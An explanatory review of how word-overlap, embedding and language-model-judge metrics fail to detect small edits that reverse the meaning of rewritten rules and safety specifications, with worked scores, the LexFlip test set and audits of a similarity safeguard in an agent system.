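# When word-overlap scores wrongly certify that a rewritten rule kept its meaning

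## What overlap scores count, and how a rule can change without moving them

Rules seldom keep their original wording. Lawyers restate statutes for lay readers, companies reduce policies to checklists, and engineers translate requirements into logic or code. AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks, summarise their own instructions to free space in their context window. Each rewrite is a transcription, and the authoritative wording it should match is the source rule. Mistakes matter most when the source is a safety specification, a set of rules for what an AI system or other machine must, may and must not do. The people who build or run the system may see only the transcription.

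Comparing a transcription with its source takes careful reading and a lot of time, so people often use a program instead. The programs that need the least computing power calculate an overlap score, a number based on the words or word sequences that two texts share. Two families of overlap score, ROUGE and BLEU, are more than twenty years old and still in regular use. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) uses both to measure how much masking personal details alters a text's meaning, and *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) uses both to judge whether shortening a prompt changed a language model's answer. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) note that such scores remain popular even though many researchers have found that they correlate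 poorly with human judgments of factual correctness.

One rule will serve as the example from here on:

> The agent must not delete a file unless the user has approved the deletion.

The rule has 14 words. Changing "unless" to "if" leaves the other 13 in the same order, but the rule now bans the deletions that the user approved instead of the ones the user did not. This is a meaning-reversing edit, a small change of wording that changes what a rule requires, permits or covers. A program that passes anything with 90% of the words in common would pass it. That would be a false certificate, a passing result for a transcription whose meaning has changed.

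### Five overlap scores

The simplest of the scores is token Jaccard. List the distinct words of each text, ignoring capitals and punctuation, then divide the number of words that are on both lists by the number that are on at least one:

Jaccard = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

S is the set of words in the source and T is the set of words in the transcription, so word order doesn't affect the score. The running rule has only 12 distinct words because "the" occurs three times.

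ROUGE counts occurrences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so the running rule contains 14 single words, 13 pairs, 12 triples and 11 runs of four. For each n-gram, take the smaller of its two counts in source and transcription, and add these up to get the number of matches. Then:

recall = matches / n-grams in the source

precision = matches / n-grams in the transcription

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

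ROUGE-1 does this with single words and ROUGE-2 with pairs. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by each text's word count and combines the two results in the same way.

Lin's *ROUGE* presented the family of scores in 2004 as a way to grade machine-made summaries against summaries by people. Even a simple manual evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference, a large American summarisation contest, would have taken over 3,000 hours. To show that the scores worked, Lin correlated each system's average ROUGE score with its average content-coverage grade from human judges, across a dozen or so competing systems. For single-document summaries of about 100 words in the 2002 contest, the correlation reached 0.99. That is a strong result about averages,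 but each average covered 295 summaries, so one summary that reversed the meaning of one sentence would hardly have affected it.

The original ROUGE also used recall alone, while current users mostly report F1. The choice matters for rules because recall alone does not penalize inserted words. "The agent must not delete a *temporary* file unless ..." covers far less than the source but still gets a perfect ROUGE-1 recall of 1.0. Under precision alone, a transcription can drop an entire exception without lowering its score. All ROUGE figures for the running rule below are F1, which penalizes both insertions and omissions.

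BLEU comes from machine translation. It multiplies together the precisions for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty if the transcription is shorter than the source:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 when the transcription has at least as many words (c) as the source (r), and e^(1 − r/c) when it has fewer. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, start from the idea that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human one, the better it is. They also checked their score against judges' opinions, and found that single-word matches correlated best with adequacy (whether the content came across) and longer matches with fluency. Their explanation was that adequacy depends mostly on getting the words right, which was a fair approximation for news stories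 translated by the weak systems of 2002.

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn took an 18-word machine translation and calculated that at least 40,320 reorderings of its phrases would keep a similar BLEU score, though most would be gibberish. They also described a contest in which human judges ranked one system first and BLEU ranked it sixth. One of that system's sentences had "will not attend" where the reference translation had "would boycott", and BLEU gave the phrase no credit even though it was correct.

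ROUGE and BLEU were designed to compare a text with an independent human version of the same content. A check on a rewritten rule uses the source rule as the reference instead, so a copy of the source gets the highest score.

### Embeddings and entailment

Some checks try to compare meaning rather than wording. Embedding similarity is the closeness of two texts after a neural network has turned each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore gives every word its own vector and compares the words of one text with those of the other. Both methods give credit for synonyms, but they often give it for opposites too. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the way the networks learn what a word is like from the words around it, since a sentence and its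 negation have nearly the same surroundings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. The cosine with the original was 0.96 when "may be available" became "may very well be available", and 0.98 when the sentence was negated.

Entailment is closer to what a checker should test. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is. "The agent must not delete any file" entails the running rule, since an agent that never deletes files never deletes one without approval, but the running rule does not entail it. If two texts entail each other, they have the same meaning for most purposes. In practice, a trained model predicts the relation, typically by classifying the pair as entailment, contradiction or neither, and its prediction can be wrong.

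### What it takes for a rule to keep its meaning

A transcription keeps the meaning of its source rule if it gives the same verdict in every case. For the running rule the cases come down to one question: has the user approved this deletion? If not, the rule forbids it. If so, the rule allows it, at least as most people would read it. (Read strictly, "unless" forbids only the unapproved deletion and leaves the approved one to other rules. Whoever checks a transcription needs to settle on a reading of the source first.) The wording can move a long way without changing a verdict, and a verdict can flip with a single word. The main ways for that to happen are these:

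- Polarity. Take out "not", and the agent must delete files that the user has not approved for deletion.
- Duty against permission. Turn "must not" into "need not", and the ban is gone. The agent merely has no duty to delete.
- An inverted condition, as when "unless" becomes "if".
- A dropped exception. The text stops after "a file", and user approval no longer makes any difference.
- Scope. "A file" becomes "a temporary file", which leaves all other files unprotected.
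- Party. The agent and the user trade places, so that the agent approves what the user may delete.
- Threshold. Suppose the rule required approval "within the last 10 minutes". With one more zero, an approval from an hour and a half ago is good enough.
- Time order. "Has approved" becomes "later approves", and the agent can delete first and ask afterwards.

These are ordinary slips, and some are hard to spot even when a reader is looking for them. El-Haj (2026), in *Arabic Financial NLP*, constructs an example in which a company forecasts better results "if demand stabilises" and the translation has "as demand stabilises". The translation keeps almost all the content but turns the condition into a background circumstance. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, applies similar kinds of edits to Quebec statutes and finds that the altered sentences have a mean token Jaccard of 0.93 with the originals.

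The direction of a change matters as much as its presence. A transcription that forbids more than its source is a strengthening, and one that forbids less is a weakening. Leaving out a clause can produce either. The running rule is a prohibition with an exception, and without the exception it also forbids approved deletions, so it is stronger. If the agent may do only what some rule permits, the same policy can be written as a permission: "The agent may delete a file if the user has approved the deletion." Without the condition, this becomes "The agent may delete a file", which is a weakening because it removes the safeguard. A weakening is usually the worse error in a safety specification, but a strengthening can also do damage. An agent under the shortened prohibition would have to leave a file of leaked passwords in place even if the user asked for its removal.

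An overlap score does not measure this difference. The shortened prohibition scores 0.67 on ROUGE-1 against its source, and the shortened permission scores 0.63. Some edits make a rule stricter in some cases and looser in others. Replacing "unless" with "if" makes the rule forbid deletions it used to allow and stop forbidding the ones it was meant to prevent.

### Scoring the rewrites

The table gives all five scores for six rewrites that change the meaning of the example rule and three that keep it. Capitals and punctuation don't affect the counts, and different forms of a word count as different words.

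| Rewrite | Meaning | Jaccard | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unless" becomes "if" | changed | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| "agent" and "user" swapped | changed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| "not" removed | changed | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| "must not" becomes "need not" | changed | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| "a file" becomes "a temporary file" | changed | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
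| Exception dropped | changed | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| "a file" becomes "any file" | kept | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| "Unless the user has approved the deletion, the agent must not delete a file" | kept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| "Before any file deletion, the agent needs user consent" | kept | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The figures follow from simple counting. Take a text of n words and replace one of them with a word that the source does not contain. Then n − 1 words still match, precision and recall are both (n − 1)/n, and ROUGE-1 has lost 1/n. With 14 words that leaves 13/14, or 0.93. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two pairs, so ROUGE-2 falls to 11/13, or 0.85. The same word belongs to three triples and four runs of four, which gives BLEU its 0.78:

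(13/14 × 11/13 × 9/12 × 7/11)^(1/4) = 0.375^(1/4) ≈ 0.78

Deleting a word lowers F1 by about half as much as substituting one. If "not" is deleted, every remaining word in the transcription matches, so precision is 1, recall is 13/14, and F1 is 26/27, or 0.96.

The scores do not depend on which word has changed. "Unless" and "a" each count for one fourteenth, so the rows for "if" and "any file" are identical in all five columns, although "if" inverts the rule and "any" leaves it as it was. No pass mark on any of these scores, or on any combination of them, can accept one rewrite and reject the other.

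The last row keeps the rule's meaning but scores low. "Before any file deletion, the agent needs user consent" has nine words, and five of them occur in the source: "file", "deletion", "the", "agent" and "user". Precision is 5/9, recall is 5/14, and F1 is 10/23, or 0.43. "Consent" earns no credit for meaning "approved". BLEU is zero because the rewrite shares no three-word sequence with the source. This faithful version scores below all six wrong ones in every column, so any pass mark low enough to accept it also accepts all of them. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives a similar example that doesn't involve rules, in which "It is freezing today" gets a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.4 and a ROUGE-2 of zero against "The weather is cold today". *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes both errors in scoring machine-written peer reviews, where "inadequate" earns no credit for "insufficient",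 while a review that uses the reference's vocabulary to argue the opposite scores well.

More order-sensitive scores do not reliably distinguish a changed rule from a reordered one. Lin used an example with swapped parties to argue for ROUGE-L. Against "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-2 gives the same score to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", whereas ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. That sentence has only four words, however. In the 14-word rule, swapping the parties still leaves a ROUGE-L of 0.86, while a harmless reordering that puts the exception first lowers it to 0.50. Reading several scores together does not solve the problem either. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* suggests that a high ROUGE-1 with a low ROUGE-2 indicates the same vocabulary in different phrasing. That reasonably describes both the swap and the reordering, so it does not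 show which of them changed the rule.

Callison-Burch and colleagues long ago objected that BLEU penalizes a missing content word no more than a missing function word, such as "the" or "of". Giving function words less weight is the obvious fix for news translation, and Lin's results support it. On one set of multi-document summaries, removing stopwords (very common words on a standard list) raised the correlation of ROUGE-1 with human grades from 0.48 to 0.86. But the same change can make the score worse for rules, because the logic of a rule depends on its small words. El-Haj warns that a generic stopword list can remove words that express negation and modality. If the list contains "not", the running rule and the version without "not" become the same text and score a perfect 1.0.

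### Edit size and meaning in real texts

The rule in the running example is only one sentence. In real texts, larger edits may be more likely to change the meaning, depending on who did the editing.

*NitiBench+* (2026) has the best data on actual law. It contains 759 Thai court cases that rest on statute sections which the legislature later amended without repealing them. The amendment changed the rule at issue in 428 of the cases and only the wording in the other 331. The benchmark measures the size of each amendment by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the overlap, over three-character sequences. The median distance was 0.34 for changes of rule and 0.10 for changes of wording, so amendments that changed the rule tended to be larger, but size was a poor guide to the individual case. For example, one amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115",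 which removed the protection that section 114 gave buyers in good faith. The benchmark also has language models answer the legal questions from the old text and from the new one, and grades the answers out of ten. Among amendments of below-median size, those that changed the rule still lowered the models' scores by 0.21 points, while changes of wording barely lowered them at any size.

Frias (2026) found the opposite relation in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Frias wrote reversals and faithful restatements of the same instructions for AI agents. The reversals had an average token Jaccard of about 0.72 with their originals, and the full restatements about 0.06. Frias's explanation is that negating an instruction adds or swaps a word or two, whereas restating it in new words replaces nearly all of them. The collections are small and come from a single project, but the mechanism is plausible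 and fits the table above.

The two results are compatible, because legislators who want a different rule usually rewrite the passage, while someone who makes a mistake restating a rule usually gets one word wrong. Transcriptions are restatements, so Frias's pattern is probably more relevant. A pass mark tuned on one kind of text can be useless or worse on another, and you can't tell from the score when this has happened.

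### Length dilutes the change

In the examples so far, a single substitution could lower ROUGE-1 by at most one fourteenth. Safety specifications are much longer than 14 words, so the loss is proportionally smaller. In a 500-word document, replacing "unless" with "if" leaves ROUGE-1 at 0.998 and BLEU at about 0.995.

Dropping an exception also lowers the score less in a longer document. "Unless the user has approved the deletion" is seven words long. When the rule is scored by itself, cutting those words lowers ROUGE-1 to 0.67, which most people would notice. When the same words are cut from a 500-word document, all 493 remaining words match, so precision is 1, recall is 493/500, and F1 is 986/993, or 0.993. In general, deleting k words out of n leaves an F1 of 2(n − k)/(2n − k), which approaches 1 as the document grows.

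Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, show that this is a general property. If two edited versions of a document disagree completely in a passage of fixed length and agree everywhere else, BLEU, ROUGE and the other popular pairwise measures all tend to 1 as the shared part grows. They also cite an earlier benchmark for updating articles with new facts, in which a baseline that copied the old article unchanged got a ROUGE score of 77.4 out of 100.

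Their remedy is to remove the shared text and score only what differs. For the running rule and its "if" version, that leaves "unless" against "if", which has an overlap of zero however long the document is. This solves the dilution problem, but the score still doesn't measure meaning, since "a" against "any" also has an overlap of zero. Removing the shared text is a good way to find the passages that someone still has to read.

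### When a false certificate is likely

Near-copying is the first thing to look for. A transcription that reuses the source's sentences scores close to 1, and any one error barely lowers that score, while a genuine rewording scores around 0.4 even without errors. If a team generates several transcriptions and keeps the highest-scoring one, it favors near-copies, including ones with errors.

Long texts make this worse, and so does averaging scores across rules. Suppose a specification has 50 rules of 14 words each, and a rewrite changes "unless" to "if" in one rule and copies the other 49 exactly. The average ROUGE-1 is 0.999. Scoring each rule separately is better because a rule that loses its exception scores 0.67, which is low enough to notice, but the inverted rule still scores 0.93.

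A fixed pass mark becomes less strict as the text gets longer. Substituting one word in n leaves a ROUGE-1 score of 1 − 1/n, so every single-word substitution passes a mark of t once the text has at least 1/(1 − t) words. That is 10 words for a pass mark of 0.90, 20 for 0.95, and 100 for 0.99.

Embedding similarity has the same weakness. Frias audited a working safeguard in an agent system that was supposed to raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60. It passed all 56 meaning-breaking edits, which scored 0.83 or higher, along with all 15 faithful rewrites. One of the meaning-breaking edits replaced "Withhold" with "Administer" in "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and scored 0.96. Even a cutoff tuned on the test data did little better than a coin flip. Some other embedding networks were considerably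 better at telling reversals from paraphrases when both shared equally many words with the original. But the best cutoff for those networks shifted by between 0.11 and 0.56 on the cosine scale as the amount of shared wording changed, so a single fixed cutoff can't suit every rewrite.

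## Testing a metric with edits that reverse the meaning

Before relying on a metric (any program that scores how well a transcription matches its source), a checker can test it on pairs of texts already known to match or not. The choice of pairs matters a lot, because even a program that only counts shared words correctly scores the pairs that are easiest to collect.

### Identical and unrelated pairs

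Two common checks are that a sentence paired with itself should get the highest score and a sentence paired with an unrelated one should get the lowest. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, applied both checks to metrics for simplified French insurance contracts, requiring a score of at least 99% for an identical pair and at most 1% for an unrelated pair. To make the second check harder, they took the unrelated sentences from two Quebec road statutes with similar vocabulary, but kept only pairs with a ROUGE score of 0.25 or less.

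A metric can pass both checks by measuring only word overlap, without measuring meaning. Suppose its score is f(J), where J is an overlap score between 0 and 1 and f is any increasing function. Identical texts have J = 1 and get the highest possible score, f(1), while texts with no words in common have J = 0 and get the lowest, f(0).

Real unrelated sentences usually share a few words such as "the", so a plain overlap score would miss the 1% bar. Rescaling fixes that. If no unrelated pair has a ROUGE-1 above 0.25, use

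f(x) = max(0, (x − 0.25) / 0.75)

Every identical pair now scores 1 and every unrelated pair scores 0. The running rule with "unless" changed to "if" scores (13/14 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.90.

A metric can also be trained to pass the checks. JUDGEBERT is a small French language model that Beauchemin and colleagues fine-tuned to predict human ratings. When trained on the ratings alone, it failed both checks on every item. After they added 594 examples of the checks to the training data, it passed both on every item. Adding such pairs to the test data also raised every metric's correlation with the labels. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94, although BERTScore itself had not changed.

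### LexFlip

Wording and meaning both change between an identical pair and an unrelated one. Baral built the LexFlip test set to change the meaning while leaving the wording almost alone. It has 373 pairs, each consisting of a French sentence from Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act or Highway Safety Code and a copy with one small edit. Six families of edits account for 310 of them:

- Modality: "doit" (must) and "peut" (may) change places.
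- Party: the insurer becomes the insured, or the reverse.
- Polarity: "ne ... pas" (not) disappears.
- Quantity: an amount becomes ten times larger.
- Scope: "tous les" (all) becomes "certains" (some).
- Time: "avant" (before) and "après" (after) change places.

The legal effect of the other 63 is less clear. They include swaps of "et" (and) and "ou" (or). An automatic grammar check removed edits that produced bad French, since a metric's score might otherwise reflect the grammar instead of the change in law. Every pair has a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.75.

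Baral scores each source sentence s three times: against itself, against its edited version s′, and against an unrelated sentence u from the same statutes. The margin is the share of the metric's range that the edit uses up:

margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

A margin of 0 means that the reversed rule scores like a perfect copy, and a margin of 1 means that it scores like an unrelated sentence. Dividing by the range makes metrics comparable, since many embedding scores never get close to zero. For BERTScore-CamemBERTv2, a version of BERTScore that uses a French language model, the three averages are 1.000, 0.982 and 0.193:

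(1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.018 / 0.807 = 0.022

Reversing the law therefore lowers the score by about 2% of the difference between the scores for a copy and an unrelated statute. The table gives the corresponding figures for other metrics, including the highest and lowest of the seven that use embeddings.

| Metric | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Copy ranked above edit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
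| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 93.3% | 0.670 |
| Entailment, transcription to source | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 77.2% | 0.473 |
| Entailment, source to transcription | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 77.7% | 0.424 |
| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 86.3% | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 99.2% | 0.079 |
| LaBSE (embedding similarity) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 100.0% | 0.039 |
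| BERTScore-CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 100.0% | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 11.3% | 0.011 |

All seven embedding metrics, with margins from 0.022 to 0.039, are less sensitive than token Jaccard to edits that reverse the meaning. Two-way entailment is far more sensitive. It takes the lower of the entailment probabilities in the two directions, which helps it detect edits that break entailment in only one direction, such as changing "all" to "some".

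### Why a perfect ranking proves little

The embedding metrics ranked the exact copy above the edited sentence in all 373 pairs, but this doesn't show that they can detect a reversed meaning. An exact copy automatically gets the maximum score, and any edit lowers the score a little. A metric that gave 1 to exact copies and 0.9999 to everything else would have the same perfect record. Someone checking a transcription rarely has an exact copy. They need to tell a reversed rule from a reworded one, and a tiny drop in score doesn't help with that.

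Two-way entailment ranked about 25 pairs wrongly, but as a share of each metric's range, the edits changed its score 17 to 30 times as much as they changed the embedding metrics' scores. It would still fail the identical-pair check. The model's mean entailment probability for a sentence paired with itself was only 0.780, and it reached 99% on just 1.3% of items, whereas the embedding metrics reached 99% on all items. A team that required metrics to pass this check would reject the most sensitive metric Baral tested and keep seven whose scores hardly change when an edit reverses the meaning.

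Baral advises reporting the score for identical pairs but not rejecting metrics because of it. That seems right. The low score is a defect, but a program can recognise exact copies by comparing characters. It would be more worrying if near-copies with harmless edits also scored low, as they may, but LexFlip can't show whether they do because it contains no such pairs.

### Some edits are harder to detect than others

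Baral also averages the margin over all 13 scorers for each kind of edit:

| Edit | Pairs | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| "not" removed | 21 | 0.333 |
| "before" and "after" exchanged | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount multiplied by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| "must" becomes "may" | 82 | 0.241 |
| "may" becomes "must" | 111 | 0.167 |
| "all" becomes "some" | 42 | 0.153 |
| "and" and "or" exchanged | 53 | 0.069 |
| Insurer and insured exchanged | 14 | 0.035 |
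| All edits, including four rules not listed | 373 | 0.155 |

These averages mix sensitive scorers with insensitive ones, so they are better for comparing edits than for judging any one metric. The party swap has the lowest average even though it changes who owes what to whom. "Must" and "may" account for 193 of the 373 pairs, so a metric's overall margin depends heavily on how it handles those two words. Someone testing a metric for a specification full of thresholds or named roles should look separately at the edits that change them.

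Negation, the textbook example, was not the hardest case in other tests either. The agent safeguard that Frias audited scored worst on changes of quantity and the weakening of "must" to "should". *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embeddings placed sentences in more than 275 languages closer to their English originals or to English versions with one change of meaning. Negation was the easiest change for the networks on all three of the paper's collections. Swapped roles, antonyms and more general terms (such as "bird" for "penguin") were harder. Accuracy was also about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, even though the edit still affected only one sentence.

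### A rating scale that counts errors

Baral's language-model judge was DeepSeek's chat model, which used a rating scale from FRJUDGE, the set of human ratings that Beauchemin and colleagues collected to train JUDGEBERT. For FRJUDGE, GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 clauses from Quebec insurance forms, and five law students rated how well each simplification kept the legal meaning. The students first chose a band: 7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, or 1 for plainly wrong. They then started at the top of the band and took off a point for each error. On this scale, a reversed duty counts as one error, the same as a missing detail.

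The judge did well on the two usual checks, giving identical pairs 10.00 and unrelated pairs 1.06, but it gave the reversed rules an average of 6.69. When Baral kept the model and varied the prompt, the margin was 0.421 with the rating scale and 0.687 with a bare instruction that left out the list of error types. Rerunning the same prompt changed the margin by only 0.002. Baral doesn't explain why 0.421 is higher than the 0.370 in the main results. Much of the judge's weakness evidently came from its instructions, and with better ones it matched two-way entailment.

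With every prompt, the judge was too lenient on changes from "may" to "must". These scored 8.02 on average, inside the "accurate" band, while changes from "must" to "may" scored 4.72. Baral concludes that the judge's scores reflect how severe a change is rather than whether the meaning is the same. With a pass mark of 7, the judge would wrongly certify a typical change from "may" to "must".

The scale also affects how metrics compare with the human ratings. The students disagreed a lot: three of them gave an average of 7.61 and the other two 4.34, and on 63% of the clauses the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. On average, one student's ratings had a correlation of 0.597 with the mean of the other four. Baral then calculated how well various metrics predicted the mean rating on test sets of 89 clauses:

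| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Margin on LexFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| BERTScore-FlauBERT | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| LaBSE | 0.409 | 0.039 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.395 | 0.670 |
| Token Jaccard | 0.303 | 0.079 |

Measuring how much the simplification shortened the text worked better than every embedding and entailment metric. This is probably because omissions were the most common error, each one lowered the score by a point, and a text with more omissions is usually shorter. But length is useless for finding a reversed duty, since changing "doit" (must) to "peut" (may) doesn't even change the number of letters.

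A high correlation with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that a metric, including JUDGEBERT, will detect a reversal. JUDGEBERT's correlation of 0.74 was the highest Beauchemin and colleagues found, but they did not compare it with length, and Baral did not run it on LexFlip. Across Baral's 13 scorers, the rank correlation between the two columns was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.75, so the data don't show whether the two are related in general.

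### The missing control

LexFlip has several limits, most of which Baral points out. No lawyers rated the edited sentences, so the labels rest on definitions. That is reasonable for "must" and "may", but less so for the 63 unclear cases. The edits come from templates, so a developer could tune a metric to them without improving it on legal text in general. All the sentences come from two statutes in one language. The edits also resemble the contrasts that fill the training data of entailment models, which may inflate the 0.670.

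The most important gap is that there is no harmless edit for comparison. Without one, a metric that drops sharply after every edit would get a high margin despite being useless. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be in a related test. They changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias. Their remedy is to compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text.

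The same control would work for a metric. For each source rule, an evaluator would make one edit that reverses the meaning and another of the same size that keeps it, then subtract the second edit's margin from the first's. In the running rule, changing "unless" to "if" reverses the meaning, and changing "a file" to "any file" keeps it. Both edits score 0.93 on ROUGE-1, so the difference is zero, and rescaling the score can't change that. Nobody has published this difference for two-way entailment on LexFlip.

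Frias included a small English-language control. For each of 20 instructions, the test set has two rewordings that keep the meaning and two that change it, with one close and one distant wording in each pair. The results depend heavily on the versions compared. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful version scores above a randomly chosen changed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Frias compared close reversals with distant paraphrases, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of embedding setup and task. With overlap held equal, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. In the narrower comparison of total reversals with paraphrases that had equal word overlap, the two best networks reached 0.79 to 0.90.

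A metric needs to pass both comparisons. The balanced one shows whether a network is sensitive to meaning at all, and the unbalanced one is closer to what happens in practice.

A metric also needs to pass on examples that its developers did not write. An entailment model that Frias tried had an AUROC of 0.831 on one collection and 0.533 on another from a separate authoring session. The second collection had only 40 items, and the interval around its result runs from 0.36 to 0.71, but the difference is still a good reason not to generalize Baral's 0.670 to all entailment models.

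### Word order and negation in other tests

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, collected 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". After training on a large set of question pairs from Quora, the language model BERT correctly classified over 90% of Quora pairs but only 33% of the PAWS pairs built from Quora questions. Much of this gap comes from the training data, in which few pairs with different meanings had high overlap and about 80% of pairs with identical words were paraphrases, so relying on overlap usually gave the right answer. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training raised BERT's accuracy on the PAWS pairs to 85%, but a simpler model that ignored word order still failed.

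*Computation Over Geometry* (2026) suggests why entailment models do better than embeddings. It used PAWS-X, a multilingual version of the same test, and found that networks compute whether two sentences mean the same thing when they process both together. Embeddings made separately don't contain that information. Embedding similarity always compares separate vectors, whereas an entailment model processes both texts at once. *MENLI* (2022) had already found a practical difference in its adversarial test on translations and summaries, where BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore did no better than chance at preferring the right text and entailment-based metrics did much better.

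ALEE cannot provide further evidence in favor of entailment checks, because Michail and colleagues used a two-way entailment check to discard edits that had not changed the meaning enough. Any edit whose change in meaning the entailment model missed was therefore left out of the test.

Word matching sometimes beats embeddings. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) compared how search systems score a document and a version of it edited to say the opposite. BM25, a standard keyword formula, preferred the original in about 84% of pairs with very small edits. Two embedding-based systems stayed between 49% and 61% whatever the size of the edit. BM25 may have matched more of the search terms in the original, so this result doesn't show that it handles negation.

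Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, ran the broadest comparison, with 18 metrics. Their texts are short programming requests from the website Stack Overflow, which a program altered in various ways. Some of the average scores were:

| Metric | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
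| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The synonyms are a rough control, though the edits are not matched for size. If an identical pair scores 1, BERTScore's margin is 0.05/0.18, or 0.28, for negation and 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, for synonyms, so the harmless edit lowers the score more than the reversal does. For GPT-4o the margins are 0.97 for negation and 0.38 for synonyms. It separates the two well, but it also gives lower scores to a lot of text that should be fine. Simpler instructions worked better, as in Baral's test. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average score for changed texts from 0.19 to 0.40.

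Some of the study's other results warrant caution. It reports a ROUGE-L of 0.00 for reordered text, which is impossible under the usual definition if the two texts share even one word. It also describes reordering as harmless in one place and as a change of meaning in another.

The fix that Nikiema and colleagues propose for computer code is also doubtful. They report that replacing cosine similarity with a score based on Euclidean distance improves results by 24% to 66% for CodeBERT, an embedding network for code. The score for programs with altered behavior fell from 0.999 to 0.758, but the score for programs with unchanged behavior fell further, from 0.998 to 0.688. The altered programs still scored higher, so the drop in scores alone doesn't show that the metric got better at telling the two apart.

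### When harmless rewording lowers the score

A metric can also wrongly reject a faithful transcription. Baral's test can't detect that error. The error matters because people start ignoring a check that keeps raising false alarms.

In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tested the scoring programs of two question-answering benchmarks, DROP and TruthfulQA, with very mild edits. They changed American spelling to British, "April 21" to "21 April", and the way times were written.

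| Score | Pairs | Original answer | Harmless variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, exact match | 12 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| DROP, word-overlap F1 | 12 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| TruthfulQA, BLEU similarity | 33 | 97.0 | 69.2 |
| TruthfulQA, ROUGE-1 similarity | 33 | 100.0 | 88.9 |

The samples are tiny and the answers short, so the exact sizes of the drops won't carry over to rules, but the mechanism will. The spelling variants lost an average of 45.7 points of F1 because "colour" and "color" count as different words, while the reordered dates lost none. A change of spelling or date format gets a BLEU of 69.2, which is lower than the 0.78 (78 on the same scale) that the running rule gets when "unless" becomes "if".

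Larger rewording lowers scores more. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) found that paraphrasing cut BLEU to slightly less than half its original value and lowered ROUGE by a smaller amount. Comparing each text with several reference wordings made the scores fairer. For rules, using several references would reduce false alarms but not false certificates, because a copy of any reference edited to reverse its meaning would still score high.

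### Scoring only the edited words

The Excision Score of Gruzinov and colleagues, which removes shared text before comparing, works with three texts: an original O, a trusted revision A, and the revision B under test. It finds a long series of words L that occurs in all three in the same order, deletes it, and applies an older score called SARI to what is left:

ES = SARI(A \ L, B \ L, O \ L)

SARI = (F_add + F_keep + P_del) / 3

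F_add and F_keep are F1 scores that compare the words B added and kept with the words A added and kept. P_del is the share of B's deletions that A also made.

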